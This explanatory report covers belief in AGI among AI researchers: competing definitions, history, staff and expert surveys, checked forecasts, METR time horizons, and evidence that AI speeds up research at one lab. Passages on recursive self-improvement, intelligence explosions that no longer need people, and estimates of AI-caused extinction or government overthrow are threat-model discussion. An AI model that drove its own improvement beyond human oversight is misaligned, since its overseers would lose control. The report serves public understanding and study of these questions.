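# Belief in artificial general intelligence among AI researchers: the charges of groupthink and quasi-religion, and the effects on lab strategy and talent

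## What is AGI belief, and how did it become the stated aim of leading labs?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. AGI belief is the conviction that such systems are close, or have only just arrived, and that they will matter more than almost anything else happening in the world. Many of the people who run and staff the leading AI companies hold this belief.

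People make three broad claims about AGI belief. The first is that it resembles a religion, with prophecies and an ultimate purpose, though no god. The second is that it is sustained by groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the poor decisions groups make when members want to agree more than they want to weigh the alternatives. The third is that it shapes whom the companies hire, which research they bet on and what they promise about safety. These claims are more independent than they look, since a group can arrive at a correct forecast through groupthink, and a belief can work like a religion for its holders and still rest on decent evidence.

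### What counts as AGI

The most influential definition of AGI comes from the Charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a high bar because the systems must do better than people, not just equal them, across most of the economy and largely unsupervised. OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, from around 2024, instead defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no reference to work.

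A second approach borrows from psychology. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) asked whether an AI can match the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. They started from a standard theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of test scores, and divided intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 percentage points each. Then they gave the models tasks adapted from psychologists' tests for people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. Since each ability is worth only 10 points, a model that stores no memories can score at most 90%, however well it does on the other nine.

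Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, defines AGI by levels of performance rather than a single threshold. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems by how they compare with skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 below all of these, at "Emerging". They thought "Competent" fitted most earlier ideas of AGI, while the Charter's definition was closer to "Virtuoso". Two people who both expect AGI by 2028 may therefore be predicting systems two levels apart.

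OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Nobody has shown that Brockman is right by the Charter's definition of AGI. OpenAI has its own benchmark of economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left it out. An outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, ran its own version, and Astra ranked lower than the model it replaced. The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test. It measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI can complete to a professional standard. The best score rose from 2.5% when the index first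 appeared to 15.8% in July 2026, before Astra came out, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a steep rise, but still far from the "most" in the Charter's definition. Even a high score would leave room for doubt. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, pointed out that tests of this kind use well-defined, self-contained tasks, while whole jobs are messier.

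Astra looks much better on a definition based on learning. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a version of the test that puts the player in unfamiliar environments, and took about half as many actions per level as human solvers. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra did this with a special "harness" (the software tools around the model). With the standard harness it scored 62.7%, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gave 66%. The president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested but declined to call it AGI, because closed puzzles leave out most of what makes the real world hard.

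Memory is probably the main obstacle under the psychologists' definition. In April 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still listed memory and learning from new experience among the unsolved problems. If Astra shares those gaps, it falls short of 100% however good its mathematics is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks by contrast that AGI already exists. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He thinks generality is the test, and that the first large language models passed it, though they were clumsy.

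By the autumn of 2026, one senior figure in the industry held that AGI had been around for years and another that it had just arrived. A third, Hassabis, put it two to three years off, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. All three were judging much the same systems. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared definitions more formally, testing the common claim that AI is already AGI because it beats an educated adult at many tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. One person did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally shouldn't carry much weight. But the underlying point seems right: better evidence about the machines will not settle a dispute about which achievements count.

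The critics Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI shift to suit whoever is raising money. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Brockman lent the critics some support when he was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler himself thinks it has become a marketing term. Such a loose term does make AGI belief hard to refute, but the belief still has content, because most believers also hold more specific views about how AI will improve, and those can turn out to be wrong.

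### Scaling, superintelligence and the "AGI-pilled"

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters, which are the numbers set during training.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), shows why people expect so much from scaling. It estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these increase "effective compute" 11.25-fold a year, which the report rounds down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade, but annual hardware spending would have to rise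 more than 9,000-fold, which the world economy isn't big enough to pay for. The report also calculates that without any growth in spending, the cost of running a fixed task would still fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. (Genewein and colleagues set the bar higher, at a system more capable than large organisations of people.) The usual route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its own, more capable successors. Simple mathematics shows why this idea excites people. Let x be the research ability of AI. If progress is proportional to ability, then dx/dt = kx, and x grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If better AI also raises the rate itself, so that dx/dt = kx², then x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which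 goes to infinity at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀). This is the literal meaning of "the singularity". No physical process does this for long, and Genewein and colleagues expect bottlenecks to bend the curve into an S-shape at some point, though they say nobody knows where.

OpenAI is planning for AI that does AI research. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company expects such research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

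These terms form an argument in which continued scaling produces AGI, AGI takes over AI research, and superintelligence follows. A sceptic can reject any step. Someone may accept that scaling works but doubt that it leads to AGI, or expect AGI but doubt the feedback loop that is supposed to produce superintelligence.

An "AGI-pilled" person, as insiders put it, has looked at the trend lines and the theory and concluded that AI will be a very big deal, perhaps bigger than any earlier technology. This definition comes from *Between Hype and History*, a review in American Affairs of *The Scaling Era* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's book of interviews with AI leaders, and it requires no belief in a particular date or design. Many people who would never use the phrase could accept this modest version of the belief. The stronger version, in which AGI is only a few years away and matters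 far more than other concerns, needs much more defending.

### Early confidence and the AI winters

Machines with human-level intelligence were already the goal in the summer of 1956, when a small group of researchers met at Dartmouth College for the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote that year that human beings are "certain kinds of very complicated machines". If that is true, building another one is an engineering problem. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His description is close to the Charter's definition of AGI, written 53 years later.

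The dominant method at the time was to write human faculties such as logic and knowledge into software by hand. Quirk (2025) recounts in *Perplexity* that this "symbolic" approach ran into serious trouble despite the field's persistent optimism. Funders cut back in response to the poor results. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of AI for the British research council, and public funding in Britain shrank. American defence funders also reduced their support during the 1970s.

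Funding recovered in the 1980s and then collapsed again. The Reagan administration, worried about Japanese competition and hopeful about military uses, put a billion dollars into a Strategic Computing Initiative. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says the programme failed even on its own terms and cites it as a warning about today's spending. The comparison is fair for the promises but weaker for the results, since the programmes of the 1980s had nothing like the present run of measurable progress.

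The term AGI appeared in the 1990s, during one of the field's "AI winters", when most researchers had retreated to narrow problems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly anything that would otherwise need a human mind. The paper went almost unnoticed. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of it, came up with the same term when Ben Goertzel needed a book title. The book, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007 and described AGI as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that can learn to solve problems its makers never anticipated. This definition did not mention economic value or require the machine to be better than people.

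This small community identified itself by the term AGI, and its members risked their reputations by doing so. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that until quite recently almost nobody believed in AGI. Genewein and colleagues, Legg among them, write that a decade ago human-level AGI counted as "far-fetched speculation". These accounts all come from people whose side has since prevailed, and who may be romanticizing their early isolation. But the accounts agree with each other, and they fit the history of a field that had gone through two funding collapses after promising too much. A young researcher in 2005 had good reasons to call the work machine learning rather than AGI.

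### Three companies

In 2010 Legg, one of the people who had coined the term "AGI", founded DeepMind in London with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI. Their aim was "solving intelligence" and then using it to solve other problems. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Altman, Brockman, Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever among its founders. Its launch announcement described "human-level AI" as capable of enormous good or enormous damage. The 2018 Charter made AGI the official mission and uses the term a dozen times, but outsiders still needed it explained. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described AGI as either the "Holy Grail" or "Pandora's Box", depending on whom you asked. The same month, Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, wrote in testimony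 to Congress that the company's goal was for "powerful artificial intelligence" to benefit everyone. This was the same mission in milder language, possibly because "AGI" still sounded odd in Washington.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its mission, as Morris and colleagues quote it, is to "ensure transformative AI helps people and society", which doesn't mention AGI. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, prefers to write about a country of geniuses in a data centre. So OpenAI explicitly names AGI as its aim, while Anthropic states essentially the same aim in other words.

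Even OpenAI has been using the term "AGI" less. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) used it only twice, once in the mission statement and once in passing, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted the document as a turn towards questions about who holds power now. The change in wording doesn't imply a loss of belief, because Altman also writes about superintelligence, which is a bigger claim than AGI.

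The idea moved from the fringe to the centre mostly because of a research result. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others at OpenAI published the "scaling laws" for language models. As a model gets more parameters, data and computing power, its error in predicting text falls smoothly, following a power law. This is roughly L ∝ C^(−α), where L is the error, C is the computing power and α is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore cuts the error by about the same percentage. Several of these researchers founded Anthropic in 2021.

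Before the scaling laws, AGI seemed to require an insight that nobody could plan for. Afterward, it seemed like something a company could budget for, because the laws let it estimate the cost of reducing a model's errors in predicting text. But the step from fewer errors to general intelligence is an inference. There is also no agreed explanation for why the laws hold. When Patel asked Amodei about this, Amodei answered that "we still don't know".

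ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, persuaded people who didn't follow AI research that AI was within reach. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), Altman said in December 2026 that most people still thought AI was out of reach when ChatGPT launched. The AI Now Institute is more critical, arguing that chatbots were brilliant marketing that made AGI, a speculative goal, look like the next planned product.

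That may well explain how the word spread after 2022, but it doesn't explain well why the founders adopted the goal. DeepMind did so twelve years before ChatGPT and OpenAI seven, when they had no such product to sell and the idea was more likely to draw skepticism than to raise prices. They did have investors or donors to win over, and a grand aim helps with that, but other ideas would have been much easier to pitch in 2010.

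### A small town

The belief is also geographically concentrated. Most of the frontier labs are in and around San Francisco, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The American Affairs reviewer says that outsiders would be surprised by how small the place is. Many of the researchers and executives know each other from university programmes, previous employers or house parties, and many live within a few miles of each other. They share news in conversations, Google Docs, informal blogs and group chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They also get it from Patel's podcast, which has grown from tens of thousands of YouTube subscribers at the start of 2024 to a million, according to Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*.

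According to the reviewer, these people try to reason from first principles and are wary of deferring to consensus. If the evidence suggests that models will keep improving with more data and computing power, they work through the implications and don't reject a conclusion just because it sounds like science fiction. They talk in probabilities, so a person can be unsure about AGI and still act on a serious chance of it. The same researcher may publish a careful technical paper one day and speculate about superintelligence on a podcast the next.

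These habits help people avoid dismissing something true because it sounds mad, a mistake plenty of experts made about AI. The habits offer less protection when everybody reasons from the same few trend lines, because a hundred people working independently from first principles will then reach the same answer, and their agreement will feel like a hundred separate confirmations.

The reviewer, who is sympathetic to this world, more or less concedes the risk and calls the book "a community talking to itself". The book has no interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who considers large language models a dead end, or with Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling. Chollet is its main dissenter. But the people in the book disagree sharply about the biggest risks and about whether scaling is enough, and the labs have very different internal cultures. The review, which the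 Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also published as *Between Hype and History* (2026), is one observer's commentary and contains no survey or count.

There is little firm evidence about how people come to the belief. Altman has described a process of "really grappling with this" that most of OpenAI's staff had already been through, and he expects the rest of the world to follow. In *Taking the AGI pill*, the sociologist Carrigan highlighted this passage from Keach Hagey's biography of Altman and called for a proper sociology of the process. He had found plenty of journalism on it, of variable quality, but had not come across any qualitative social science.

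## How widely is the belief shared, and how have its forecasts turned out?

Several groups have tried to measure how many people believe in AGI. Nearly everyone who answered a poll at Anthropic expects AI to do extraordinary things by 2030. Outside experts expect less progress, and later, and academics seem more doubtful than researchers at the labs. The size of these gaps is hard to estimate because every study asked a different question.

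### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 and weighted the sample to match the population, while 1,334 employees answered an internal poll, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. When Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure had risen to 44%.

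A system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry without being able to run an office, so the questions about people's own jobs are a better measure of belief in AGI. More than half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers think so about their own jobs. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reported that the median employee also thinks AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. An AI with that ability would be most of the way to recursive self-improvement.

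Anthropic employees and the American public largely agree about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each group thought a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten employees thought AI would be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of Americans said AI would never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of Anthropic employees said so for any task.

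TecnoAndroid reasonably inferred that private access to better models doesn't explain the gap. If it did, the two groups would also disagree about what AI can do now, but their disagreement is about how fast it will improve. Experience does explain some of the gap, since 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to handle at least seven of the poll's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. The figure for Anthropic staff was 96%, so regular users were less than halfway between the non-users and the staff. The rest of the gap could come from watching several generations of models improve from the inside, or from people who already believed in AGI applying to work there. The poll can't separate these explanations. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because its value depends on what people expect AI to do later.

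### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would therefore delay the date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, on the same condition, expected it in 2047.

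That "if" moves the date more than it seems to. An expert who gives 80% to AGI this century, and even odds of it by 2050 if it comes at all, is giving only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. To reach a plain 50%, the conditional probability has to climb to 62.5%, and on the panel's figures that happens in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the medians may come from different people.)

The Institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist, so the answers partly depend on how reluctant panelists expect others to be to agree. In an earlier wave, the Institute reported answers to a question of this type as though they were ordinary probabilities, and it revised the report after readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the mistake. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra came out, so its forecasts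 may already be outdated.

Another question on the same survey comes closer to measuring the strong form of AGI belief. The Institute asked experts how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, they put the chance of AI being comparable to electricity at 35%, to agriculture at 24%, and to the rise of humans at 11%. If the last two count as the strong belief, the average expert gives it a little over one chance in three. That is far from conviction, though very few people at a frontier lab would call it scepticism. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that nearly all of the panel's earlier forecasts also fell far short of what lab leaders were warning about.

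### Labs and universities

The best evidence on how lab researchers differ from academics comes from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

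The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building successively better AI, at an increasing pace, until the process no longer needs people. They asked the researchers whether they expected this and which parts they doubted. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the 25 transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, such as a shortage of computing power or data.

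Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics' views varied widely, and several thought automation would take conceptual breakthroughs. People who had left the labs had mixed views. But views didn't always follow affiliation. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while one frontier-lab researcher rejected the "all or nothing" picture and expected gradual change.

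Both sides had explanations for the divide. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out to be false. Academics described scepticism as part of their professional culture, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This caution isn't irrational, since the field had been through two funding collapses. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs answer to investors and benefit from exaggerating. The few with experience of China or Europe reported much less interest in AGI there, and a professor from China said that Chinese companies mostly wanted to make money with AI.

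These interviews help show how people reason, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many researchers hold a view. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. Researchers who never think about the topic were therefore unlikely to be included. Of the 25 participants, 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but this doesn't show that four-fifths of AI researchers agree. Field also coded the themes alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories used in the charts.

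Two older surveys had much bigger samples. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. It asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the answer was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do all tasks can do all occupations, and the second date should come no later than the first. It came 69 years later. The likeliest explanation is that most researchers had no settled date in mind and produced one when the questionnaire demanded it. (What researchers think their colleagues believe is yet another matter.)

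The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, published the other survey in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This question was about the method rather than the date, though people often cite the result against short timelines. A person can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect researchers to find what is missing soon. Hassabis, who lists several unsolved problems but forecasts AGI in two or three years, comes close to that position.

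### Predictions that have come due

Enough of the predictions for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked to compare the two sides. Musk, who founded the lab xAI, made his prediction in an interview in April 2024. Altman made two in his essays *Reflections* and *The Gentle Singularity*, and Amodei made one at the Council on Foreign Relations. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might automate AI research.

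Marcus, one of the doubters, published a list of 25 predictions for 2025. Other forecasts come from people with no stake in the debate. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) compared the probabilities that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters gave in its 2022 tournament with what happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalled that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a small speed-up for 2026.

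Several of the outcomes depend on the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. Two analyses from the same month examined *AI 2027*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario's task lengths with real work, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, checked its research speed. The second group includes people who wrote the scenario and were therefore assessing their own work.

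| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year", or within two years | Missed. In July 2026 the best AI completed 15.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | Mostly missed. The best agent completed 2.5% of the same index's projects when it appeared late that year |
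| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Missed for the software industry. Amodei later said it held inside Anthropic |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | By late 2026, AI handles coding tasks that take people months (Naam) | Missed. Public models reach about 27 hours (Kinniment and colleagues) |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI speeds up AI research, with a date for each level of speed-up | About five months ahead of schedule, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right (Lifland and colleagues) |
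| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring systems that can find novel insights | Correct, most clearly in mathematics |
| Superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 2.3% and 8.6% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI reached gold level in July 2025 |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025, and agents unreliable outside narrow uses | Broadly correct |
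| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI speeds up AI progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times (Zvi) | Too low, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right |
| Median expert, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026: 3.4 hours (Forecasting Research Institute) | A model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |

Forecasts that AI would quickly change workplaces were premature, while numerical forecasts of how well it would do at mathematics and programming were too low. Even insiders underestimated its performance in those two fields. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made at the start of 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

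No single row is strong evidence, since an event with a 2.3% probability does sometimes happen. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Those scores are close to the worst possible, but they come from only one question. Marcus's success is also weak evidence, because anyone who had predicted "no AGI this year" every January since the Dartmouth workshop would have been right about seventy times without knowing anything about computers. He made the same prediction for 2026, though Brockman would dispute that it has come true.

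### How good are the machines now?

METR's measurements probably do more than any other evidence to persuade people that AGI is near. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. This horizon was about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

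Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). In the summer of 2025, one of Field and colleagues' lab interviewees assumed a doubling every four months and thought a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away, which would put it in the spring of 2027. The trend is slightly ahead of that forecast, at 27 hours in November 2026.

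The growth rate is more reliable than any particular horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean 12 hours or 62. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

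Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because a computer marks the tasks, they involve no colleagues, and mistakes rarely have consequences. He also considered the human testers a tiny and biased sample of METR's peers. His verdict seems too harsh for software, since the labs' own records of real work trend in the same direction. But those records also show a large gap between performance on the benchmark and on the job.

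OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents on actual research tasks at the company. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI concluded that humans remain central to the research.

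At an 80% success rate, Naam found time horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Popular extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

Some of this gap is an artefact of how METR measures task length. It times people who are new to the code, and someone who knows the code well may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of very roughly two or three hours on real work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Unfamiliarity alone could explain that difference, but not the factor of 33 at the 80% level. The agents seem to be about as capable as the benchmark suggests but much less reliable, which matters a lot to anyone planning to replace a research team with them. The comparison is crude, since METR tested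 public models and OpenAI estimated its task lengths in its own way.

Models are also weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where labs can easily reward correct answers. A year earlier, most of Field and colleagues' interviewees had similarly expected AI to get good at carrying out research before it got good at deciding what to research.

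### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The believers' argument depends most on the step from AGI to recursive self-improvement, and the first outside evidence on that step came in November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

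Lifland and colleagues responded within a week. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term means roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. All of them now expect this in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

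This is a big change to base on one report, especially one that outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. METR added that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations. Naam cited work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, part of the speed-up has little to do with the feedback loop of AI improving AI that a self-sustaining explosion needs.

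Believers don't agree among themselves either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50% and thought some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. If METR read the hidden evidence correctly, the report does establish that AI now makes a noticeable difference to the speed of research at one lab, a much larger difference than Greenblatt had expected.

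### From capability to salvation or extinction

None of this tells anyone whether AI will save or destroy humanity. The believers' good record on mathematics and programming supports only the first half of those claims. The probability of extinction from superintelligence can be written as

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction, given superintelligence)

Someone who gave 20% to the first term and 10% to the second would have a total of 2%. Certainty that superintelligence is coming would raise that total to 10%, so the capability forecasts matter a great deal. But time-horizon charts don't bear on the second term, which depends on whether people can control such systems, how carefully companies deploy them and what governments do. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human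 extinction. Many of the same researchers didn't expect AI to do every task until the second half of the century.

A forecaster who was right about capabilities perhaps deserves some extra credibility on extinction, since being right early suggests a willingness to follow an argument to an odd conclusion. But predicting a doubling time means extending a trend with many data points, and there are none for what happens after superintelligence. The warnings have nonetheless become more specific. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in November 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called this an outlier even among people who fear AI most, who generally think in terms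 of a few years. If no such disaster happens by May 2027, that won't refute him, because he claimed only a reasonable chance. A long run of such warnings with no disaster would count against the people making them, and comparisons with failed prophecy would then be relevant.

The hopeful version of the belief may instead underestimate how slowly people and organisations change. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of this change will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously. But a lab can train a model in months, while a hospital or a court may need years to reorganise around it. The workplace predictions in the table failed in the way they would expect.

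Economic growth should show who is right. The researchers calculated from the answers to Anthropic's survey that the median employee's expectations implied growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median American adult's implied 5.4%, according to IT之家. The US economy grew by 2.2% last year. Kapoor and his co-authors' argument is less reassuring about extinction, however, because a dangerous system could do its damage from inside one company, long before hospitals and courts adopted it.

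## In what ways does AGI belief resemble religion?

Whether AGI belief is a religion depends partly on the definition, which scholars have disputed for more than a century. Some define religion by its content. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined it as belief in spiritual beings, which clearly excludes AGI belief, because believers expect a machine that runs on chips and electricity. Others define religion by what it does for people. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, defined it as a system of beliefs and practices about sacred things that unites its followers in one moral community. The theologian Paul Tillich defined faith as "ultimate concern", meaning whatever a person takes more seriously than everything else. There is a good case that AGI belief meets these functional definitions, at least for people whose work, friends and sense of right and wrong all center on it.

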